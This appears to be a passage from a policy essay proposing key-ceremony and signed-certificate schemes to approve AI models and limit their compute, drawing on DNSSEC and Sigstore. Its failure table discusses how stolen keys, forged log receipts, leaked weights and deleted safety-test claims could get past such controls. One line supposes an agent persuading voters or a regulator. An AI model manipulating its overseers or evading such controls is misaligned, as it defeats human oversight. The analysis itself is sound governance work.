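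Access is valuable even with redactions, because METR used it to disagree with Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) found that the section on automated research in an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey with too few participants and badly framed questions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had crossed the company's early warning threshold.

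A keyholder who has to sign or refuse would find it hard to act on an answer of "plausible". The parties would need to decide in advance whether the developer must show that a model is safe or the keyholders must show that it is dangerous. ICANN faced a similar choice in 2017, when it postponed its first root key replacement because of confusing reports from resolvers. BTW Media concludes that evidence too weak to prove harm can still justify a delay. However, ICANN made that judgement itself, without a vote by its Crypto Officers. It could also wait without falling behind, because it had no competitor. An AI developer that postpones a release for a year may lose its lead, so it will press for a rule under which doubtful evidence counts in its favour.

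### The power to block

Sastry and colleagues noted that requiring several signatures both spreads power and concentrates it. A developer acting alone can expose everybody to a risk that most people would reject. If ten developers consider the same dangerous project, and each has a 5% chance of mistakenly thinking it safe, there is about a 40% chance that at least one goes ahead. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse, because the most optimistic developer decides for everyone. Requiring a second and third party to agree makes it much less likely that a dangerous project goes ahead by mistake.

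If every signature is required, the most pessimistic signatory decides for everyone. A signatory could also use its veto to protect its own AI industry or win a trade concession. Vetoes can defeat the purpose they were created for, as when environmental reviews delay wind farms. A government that blocked a model for its ability to find software flaws might also block the best tool for fixing them.

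A rule that tolerates one refusal avoids most of this problem if the signatories judge independently. Suppose, for illustration, that each signatory mistakenly approves 30% of dangerous training runs and rejects 10% of safe ones.

| Who decides | Dangerous runs approved | Safe runs blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One regulator | 30% | 10% |
| All of five independent signatories | 0.24% | 41% |
| Any four of five independent signatories | 3.1% | 8.1% |
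| Five signatories who all follow one shared report | 30% | 10% |

Requiring four of five independent signatories to agree works better than relying on one regulator on both counts, but five signatories who follow the same report do no better than one. Before adding signatories, it makes sense to ask whether each would bring its own evidence or expertise. Each also needs enough detail about the planned run to judge it, which creates another place where a developer's secrets could leak. Sastry and colleagues therefore wanted to carefully limit what signatories receive, but withholding information makes the run harder for them to judge.

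Vetoes could also be made harder to abuse by requiring signatories to give written reasons based on criteria agreed before the run, and not counting refusals on any other ground. This would discourage crude bargaining, though a government could still present a commercial objection as a safety concern. Such a claim would be difficult to disprove when the evidence is as uncertain as METR found it.

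### Company staff, experts, regulators and states

Four kinds of keyholder have been suggested for the various AI schemes, and each has a different weakness.

| Keyholder | Expertise | Independence from the developer | Exposure to pressure | Democratic authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company staff | They know the model best | None | Managers control their jobs | None |
| Outside experts | High, if they can see the data | Limited when the company controls access | Companies, funders and future employers | None of their own |
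| A national regulator | Depends on whom it can hire | Good, unless staff and industry are too close | Ministers, legislators and lobbyists | Comes from elected lawmakers |
| Several states | Varies widely | Weak in states that depend on a developer | Rivals and powerful allies | Each democracy answers only to its own citizens |

Outside experts are better able to stop a company's chief executive than its employees, who cannot do so reliably. METR took no payment from Anthropic, although it accepted free use of the company's models, mostly to analyse data. But its access depended on Anthropic's permission. A company that disliked an evaluator's findings could invite a different one next time, and it would have more reason to do so if the evaluator's signature could stop a release. An expert keyholder therefore needs a right of access that the company can't withdraw, and a fixed term of office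 would help.

Nobody elected METR or the root's Crypto Officers. That matters little for the officers because they don't decide who gets a domain. But a keyholder who approves a dangerous model, or blocks a useful one, decides for millions of people who never chose that keyholder. ARI (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute, wrote to the US Senate in September 2026 that the government, not AI companies, should set binding safety standards. They also asked for compulsory independent audits, since voluntary ones cover only what companies allow.

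States have the authority to make such decisions for their own people, and they can use the law to collect evidence. But a state that hosts a leading developer gains tax revenue and military advantages, which give it a reason to approve. A state without one may have more reason to refuse. Neither can claim to represent people in other countries who would share the risk.

### The case for one accountable regulator

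Shared signatures can also make responsibility harder to assign. If a model that five governments approved causes a disaster, each can say it relied on the other four, whereas a single regulator has nobody else to blame. Legislators can question its head, courts can review its reasons, and a developer whose application it rejects knows where to appeal. One regulator can also gather scarce experts in one place instead of competing with four others for them.

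The latest proposals in the United States take this approach. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare three of them, none of which is law. All would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. They differ in who does the testing and in what a developer must do before a release:

- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer could release an advanced model. Independent verification organisations would take part in the evaluations.
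- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with support from both parties, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use as well as before release. The regulator could also require limits on how fast a model's capabilities grow.
- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would also rely on independent verification organisations, but it would set no binding federal safety standards.

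Under the MONITOR Act, an outside organisation would test the model, but one government department would decide whether to approve or reject it. Requiring the department to publish its reasons when it overruled the testers might provide many of the benefits of a second signature without giving anyone else a veto. The SAFE AI Act would make the government less dependent on others' tests, but the government would then both collect the evidence and act on it. Hashim and colleagues consider this Act the strongest of the three, though most of its measures would take 18 months to come into effect.

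A single regulator is probably the better choice for controlling an ordinary commercial developer, but it is much weaker when the government itself wants the model. The Commerce Secretary serves at the president's pleasure, so a president who wanted to approve a military system could replace a secretary who refused. MacAskill's split key is meant to restrain the American government, which an American regulator could not do. Other countries would also have no say over a model that could harm them.

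The two approaches can also be combined. The regulator would judge the model and publish its decision, and outside keyholders would sign the permit only if it matched that decision and the regulator had followed its own procedure. People like the root's Crypto Officers could do this without AI expertise. They could prevent a government from secretly authorising a model that its regulator had never examined, but they would have no grounds for refusing a bad decision that the regulator had made openly and by the rules.

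## Using a key ceremony to sign permissions for AI systems

If a regulator judges a model and the keyholders only confirm that the regulator followed its own procedure, the keyholders can do their job by signing a page of text, without access to the weights. This is the closest AI counterpart to the root ceremony, in which the keyholders help to sign a short list of keys and Verisign handles the root zone itself.

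Keyholders could sign at least four kinds of statement about an AI system.

| Statement | What the keyholders can check | What they cannot learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| This file is model X (a fingerprint) | That the file's hash matches the developer's | Whether X is safe |
| The developer may release model X | That the test reports give the same hash | Whether the tests were good enough |
| Enclaves may load the weights into this program | That the program matches the reviewed source code | Whether the reviewers missed a way to export the weights |
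| This key may issue chip licences until 10 April | That the key belongs to the licensing body | Whether that body will use it wisely |

Lists of permitted software and the authority to issue licences are most like the root key's signatures, because they can expire and the keyholders can decline to renew them. Withdrawing a release approval has no effect once the developer has published the weights. A fingerprint identifies a file and needs no renewal.

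### Sigstore's root signing

Software developers already use a similar arrangement. Sigstore is a free service for signing open-source software, so that users can check who published it. It broadcast its first root key ceremony live on the web in June 2021. According to Sigstore's *A New Kind of Trust Root*, the first five keyholders were two employees of the software company Red Hat, one from Google and two university researchers. Any later change needed a majority of the five keys, so someone who controlled both Red Hat employees would have needed only one more keyholder.

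Each keyholder has their own complete key on a small USB device. They sign the same file separately, and users' software counts the signatures. The DNSSEC Crypto Officers, by contrast, unlock a single shared key. With separate keys, a thief could not get the whole root by stealing one central device.

The file that Sigstore's keyholders sign lists the keys and certificates of its online services. Sigstore's playbook requires signatures from three of the five keyholders. Keys in Google's cloud sign the records that change often, including those that show users they have the latest version. This division resembles the one between the root key and Verisign's zone key. According to the playbook, organisers should schedule the next signing a month before the root file expires.

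Sigstore's keyholders no longer need to meet in person to sign. The Sigstore keyholder manual describes two or three scheduled signings a year, plus unexpected ones. Each keyholder reads the proposed changes online, signs them on their own computer and submits the signature for automatic checking. Border closures like those of 2020 would not stop them from signing, but nobody watches them sign. They also use the same signing tool and read the proposal on the same website, so they share some of the weakness that thieves exploited at Bybit.

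### What a signed model proves

In 2025, Sigstore's developers and several companies worked with the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, to extend this kind of signing to AI models. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes the format. The publisher's software hashes every file that belongs to the model, including the weights and settings, lists the hashes in a manifest, and signs the manifest. The recipient checks the signature and recomputes the hashes, which will not match the manifest if even one weight has changed.

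Companies are already using model signing. According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has signed all the models it publishes in its catalogue since March 2025. Google's model-sharing site, Kaggle, worked with the developers to sign models automatically as people upload them. IBM's *Signature verification* still calls the feature experimental.

Like the root key's signatures, model signatures show origin and integrity, not safety. According to Sigstore's *Threat Model*, a signature made with Sigstore's usual method proves that someone logged in to a particular account at a particular time and signed the file. It doesn't prove that the account's owner logged in, that they should have signed, or that the file is any good.

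This limit is more serious for models than for ordinary software. In OpenSSF's *Signing the Future* (2026), Mihai Maruseac, who leads the foundation's AI working group and works on security at OpenAI, explains that people can find out whether a model is malicious only by running it, not by inspecting its weights. Maruseac also mentions interns who sabotaged other interns' training runs by tampering with saved copies of a model. Checking a signature would expose the tampering if the software had signed the copy beforehand, but a copy signed afterwards would pass the check. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), another industry group, therefore recommends signing as early as possible.

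CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) also describes signed claims about how a developer made a model and what properties it has. A testing organisation could sign a statement that the model with a given fingerprint scored 90% on a safety test. Keyholders would know that the result belongs to the model they are considering, but they would still have to trust the tester. CoSAI's remedy for a false claim is to trust its author less in future. That works reasonably well for ordinary software, but even one false claim about a very dangerous model could lead to unacceptable harm.

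Omitting a claim can mislead as much as making a false one. OpenSSF plans to collect all the claims about a model in one file in version 2 of the format. Maruseac points out that if each claim is on its own line, as in the first proposal, someone could delete a line. A developer could then delete a failed safety test and leave the passed ones. Keyholders can guard against this by setting a list of required tests in advance and refusing to sign if one is missing.

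### A two-level design

The following design is an illustration that nobody has built. An operator runs an AI service on 8,000 chips. Seven keyholders from separate organisations each have a signing key in their own HSM. Every quarter, at least four of them sign a certificate with these contents:

| Item | Value in the example |
|---|---|
| Operator's key | The public key for checking the operator's permits |
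| Models | Fingerprints of two models |
| Software | Hash of the program that runs them |
| Chips | Hash of a list of 8,000 chip identities |
| Computing limit | 2,250 hours per chip, or 18 million chip-hours in total |
| Validity | 1 January to 10 April 2027 |
| Log | Public key of the log that must record each permit |
| Serial number | One higher than on the previous certificate |

The certificate covers a 90-day quarter and a ten-day overlap with the next one. A chip that never stops uses 2,160 hours in 90 days, so the limit leaves a margin of about 4%. The system then works as follows:

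1. On 1 December, the operator circulates the draft certificate, along with the regulator's published decision on each model. The keyholders recompute the hashes on their own equipment.
2. At least four keyholders sign the certificate at a witnessed ceremony.
3. The operator enters the certificate in the public log and sends it to the chips. A guarded processor beside each chip checks the signatures and looks for its chip on the list.
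4. When a chip loads its part of a model, the guarded processor hashes that part and compares the result with the approved fingerprint.
5. Every hour, the guarded processor generates a random number. The operator's online key signs a permit that contains this number, the chip's identity, the model and an allowance of one hour.
6. The log records the permit and returns a signed receipt with the time. The guarded processor accepts the permit only if the receipt arrives within ten minutes and is dated before the certificate expires.
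7. The chip runs for an hour. It stops if it has no new permit or has used up its 2,250 hours.

The random number prevents a permission from being reused, as in Petrie's embedded off-switch, and the receipt gives the chip a date that the chip's owner cannot change. Checking the weights is quick. If a one-terabyte model is divided among eight chips, each guarded processor hashes 125 gigabytes, which takes about a minute at two gigabytes a second.

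The keyholders sign one certificate a quarter, while the operator's key signs about 17 million permits and must therefore stay online, like Verisign's zone key. *Supporting DNSSEC Key Signing Ceremonies*, by van Halderen and van Rijswijk-Deij, describes a program that follows a prepared "recipe" and makes no decisions, so staff can check and rehearse every step beforehand. The keyholders in this example could use the same approach, settling any arguments about the model before the ceremony.

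Because the certificate identifies a model by a fingerprint of its weights, an operator that retrains the model even slightly to correct a fault needs a new certificate. An operator that fine-tunes models for thousands of customers could hardly use the scheme in this form. The fingerprint also doesn't cover the tools a model can use, and the same weights are more dangerous with a web browser and a bank account than in a chat window. OpenSSF plans to extend its format to the files that configure AI agents, and the certificate could include hashes of those files too.

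### What the public log records

The log is meant to make secret permits difficult to issue. It hashes every entry, hashes the results in pairs, and continues until only one value is left. Changing or deleting an old entry would change this final value. Outside monitors regularly save the value and compare their copies, in case the operator shows different versions of the log to different people. If the log has 17 million entries, a chip needs only 25 hashes, or 800 bytes, to check that its permit is included.

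Sigstore uses a log like this for signed models. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains that the log prevents a rogue insider from releasing a model in the company's name unnoticed, because the company can search it for signatures it did not expect. In the two-level design, the operator would similarly compare the logged permits with its own records, and the keyholders would check the total against the computing limit.

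A fully public log would reveal how many chips an operator uses and when, which rivals would like to know and anyone planning an attack might too. The operator could publish the certificates in full but only hashes of the permits, and give the permits' details to the keyholders. The public could still count the permits but would have to rely on the keyholders to read them.

### *Resourced Authority*

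*Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, August 2026) similarly separates the slow decision about whether an AI agent may run from the fast enforcement of that decision on the chip. At the end of each decision period, the governing body signs a licence that names the model, a computing budget, a time window and a policy. The chip then measures the agent's use and halts when the budget or the time runs out.

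Their chips never have to contact the governing body while the agent is working. In the two-level design, each chip needs a new permit every hour, so a network failure would stop the service, but the keyholders can also stop the service within an hour instead of waiting for a licence to expire. An operator could issue six-hour permits to reduce the effect of short failures, but a deliberate stop would then take up to six hours.

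Chandra and colleagues let the people affected by an agent decide whether it runs. They contribute units of a special currency for or against it, and the support on each side is

S = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²,

where the c's are the individual contributions. Five supporters who give 4 units each produce (5 × 2)² = 100. A single opponent who gives 36 produces only 36, although the opponent has spent more than the five supporters together. The formula therefore favours broad support over wealth. An agent needs a larger margin to start than to continue, and a separately certified safety ceiling limits its budget however popular it is.

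The vote is ineffective if someone can sign a licence without regard to it. Chandra and colleagues call custody of the signing key "a first-class trust assumption" because whoever holds the key is in effect the governing authority. They list a regulator, an escrow agent and a group of stakeholder representatives with a signing threshold as possible holders, but do not work out a procedure. A ceremony like the one used for the DNSSEC root key would suit this task well because the result of the vote is public, so the keyholders and witnesses could check the licence against it.

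Their voting method would suit an agent that allocates a city's electricity. They consider general-purpose chatbots and weapons poor candidates, and they exclude catastrophic and irreversible harm. They also leave open how to stop a capable agent from persuading the voters who control its budget. The two-level design avoids that problem by leaving the decision to a regulator, although an agent might try to persuade the regulator too.

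### Five ways it could fail

| Failure | Prevented | Detected | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone steals the operator's key | Use of unlisted chips or models | Unexpected permits in the log | Harm done before anyone reads the log |
| Too few keyholders sign | A stop, if they resolve it within 40 days | Immediately | The cost to users of a longer absence |
| The weights leak | Use on listed chips without a permit | Only if someone finds a copy | Use on all other hardware |
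| Keyholders approve a dangerous model | Use of another model's test results | Only when evidence of danger appears | Dangers that the tests did not reveal |
| The operator misuses an approved model | Use beyond the computing limit | Seldom | The purpose of the work |

A stolen operator key is of little use unless the thief also has access to the listed chips. The worst case is an intruder who has taken over the operator's data centre and wants to keep the model running. The operator should then see permits in the log that it did not issue. Suppose that the operator or any one keyholder can order the log to reject further permits under the certificate. The chips would then receive no more receipts, and all of them would stop within an hour. To restart the service, four keyholders would have to sign a certificate for a new operator key.

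This remedy would not work if the intruder had also stolen the log's key, because they could forge receipts and keep the chips running until the certificate expired, up to 100 days later. Requiring receipts from two independent logs would make that harder. Somebody also has to read the log's entries. Sigstore's threat model stresses that detection depends on monitoring, and Sigstore (2026) reported in the first quarter of this year that a website for monitoring its own log was still under construction.

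DNSSEC has no equivalent of the hourly receipt. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator DPS November 2020* (2020) requires Verisign to replace a compromised zone key within a reasonable time. Even after the replacement, a thief who could intercept a victim's traffic could keep sending an old key set that included the stolen key until the signature on that set expired. These signatures are valid for up to 21 days.

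**Failure to reach a quorum** should be rare. At the 10% absence rate used earlier, quarterly ceremonies that need four of seven keyholders would fall short about once in 90 years. The previous certificate remains valid until 10 January, so the keyholders would have 40 days from 1 December to get a fourth signature. They could also sign remotely in an emergency, as Sigstore's keyholders do.

If they still failed, the service would stop, and the idle chips would cost $384,000 a day at $2 per chip-hour. Staff could not drill open a safe and sign in the keyholders' place, because each keyholder has their own key. That preserves the keyholders' power to refuse, but other people need to be able to tell whether a keyholder refused or just couldn't attend, for example because of a missed flight. Keyholders who object could sign a short refusal and enter it in the log.

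The design can do almost nothing to control leaked weights, because the thief would run them on other chips. A fingerprint can confirm that a file found online is the operator's model, if nobody has altered it. But it can also help a thief sell the file, since buyers could check that it is genuine. The operator could avoid this by including a secret random number in the hashed data and giving the number only to the keyholders and the chips.

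One weakness of the 4-of-7 rule is **mistaken approval**. In the table, keyholders judge independently and err at the rates used in the earlier comparison of regulators, 30% for dangerous models and 10% for safe ones.

| Rule | Dangerous models approved | Safe models blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 4-of-7 | 12.6% | 0.3% |
| 5-of-7 | 2.9% | 2.6% |
| 6-of-7 | 0.4% | 15% |

A 4-of-7 rule is good for keeping a service running but lets through too many dangerous models. Requiring five signatures to add a model and four to renew one would make sense, much as Chandra and colleagues require a larger margin to start an agent than to let it continue. However, if the keyholders check only whether the regulator followed its procedure, they won't catch a mistake it made while following that procedure, whatever the threshold.

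The certificate would still limit the damage from a mistake. The operator could run the model only on the listed chips, and the keyholders could stop the model within an hour of learning about the danger.

**Misuse within the permit** is the hardest failure to address. An operator could use an approved model to break into a competitor's computers, and every hash, signature and permit would be valid, while the log would show only that the chips were busy. If the operator used 1% of its chips for this, those 80 chips, or ten servers, would produce about 390 billion tokens in a quarter at 5,000 tokens a second per server.

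Chandra and colleagues explain why better chips would not solve this. Hardware can attest to facts such as which model ran and how much computing it used, but it cannot determine whether the result was harmful. They leave that judgement to an audit or a court-like process, with a chance to appeal. The keyholders could make such audits a condition of the next certificate. The audits would probably catch careless operators more often than those who hid their misuse well.

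Signing a model's outputs would help investigators trace some of the harm. Sharif observes in a draft technical standard that Sigstore signs model files but not their outputs, and that no system in regular use signs each output and ties it to a specific model version. Such signatures could show which model wrote a malicious program, but an operator that wanted to hide its role could remove them before using the program.

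### The operator and Verisign

The operator in this design has the same role as Verisign. The keyholders decide which key the operator may use and for how long, but they aren't involved in its daily decisions. Their certificate is more specific than the root key's signature, which specifies keys and dates but does not limit what Verisign puts in the root zone. An equivalent certificate for Verisign would list the top-level domains it could include.

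Even so, an AI operator has much more freedom than Verisign, which maintains the root zone. The root zone is public, and the owners of top-level domains have a strong incentive to watch for false entries. An AI service handles millions of private requests, and someone harmed by its output may never learn that a model was involved. The operator can also profit from misuse more easily than Verisign could from a false entry, because Verisign's business would be in danger as soon as anyone discovered the entry.

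The AI keyholders could threaten to withhold a signature more credibly than the root's keyholders can. If ICANN refused to sign Verisign's next keys and had no replacement ready, validation would fail all over the internet, so its threat is hardly credible. Refusing to sign one AI operator's permissions would interrupt only that operator's service, and many of its customers could switch to another. The threat would become less credible if hospitals, banks and government offices all came to depend on the same operator.

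An outside body could also share day-to-day control by adding its own signature to every hourly permit, so that the operator could no longer issue permits alone. The outside body's computer would have to sign automatically, about twice a second for 8,000 chips, and would stop signing if staff raised an alarm. But unless the outside body could also inspect the requests, it would learn no more about what the model was doing than the log records.

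### What keyholders could start signing now

The upper level needs no new technology. Keyholders could sign certificates with existing HSMs, use OpenSSF's format for the fingerprints and record everything in a log like Sigstore's. Agreeing on a procedure and persuading an operator to take part would be harder than setting up the equipment.

The lower level could begin as software that checks hourly permits, much as OpenAI's Control Room already checks permission before a research job receives model output. This would protect against mistakes and some intruders, but not against an operator who changed the software.

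A cloud company could enforce part of the certificate more independently if the operator rented its chips. Ansari classes access control by cloud companies as currently deployable and notes that their billing records already show chip-hours. The company could therefore refuse to supply chips without a valid certificate and stop at 18 million chip-hours, but it could not easily tell which model its customer was running. Enclaves could help with that, but large models need several chips, and Ansari reported in April 2026 that the protected mode on AI chips did not yet cover jobs that used several together.

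The full design requires a guarded processor that checks the certificate, the weights and the permits, and that resists tampering by its owner. No AI chip has one. Nvidia's H100 has counters for operations, memory use and power, but they are designed for finding faults, and Ansari considers them the weakest option against a determined owner because firmware can reach them. Ansari cites an estimate of five and a half to eight years to develop secure on-chip controls and deploy enough of them, roughly the same as the estimate for guarantee processors.

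The chips' designers would also have to plan for quantum computers, which may eventually break today's common signature methods. Sigstore's community has proposed a timetable for moving to methods that should resist them. A chip with the keyholders' public keys built into its circuits cannot make that change through an update, as software can, so the guarded processor should support the new methods from the start.
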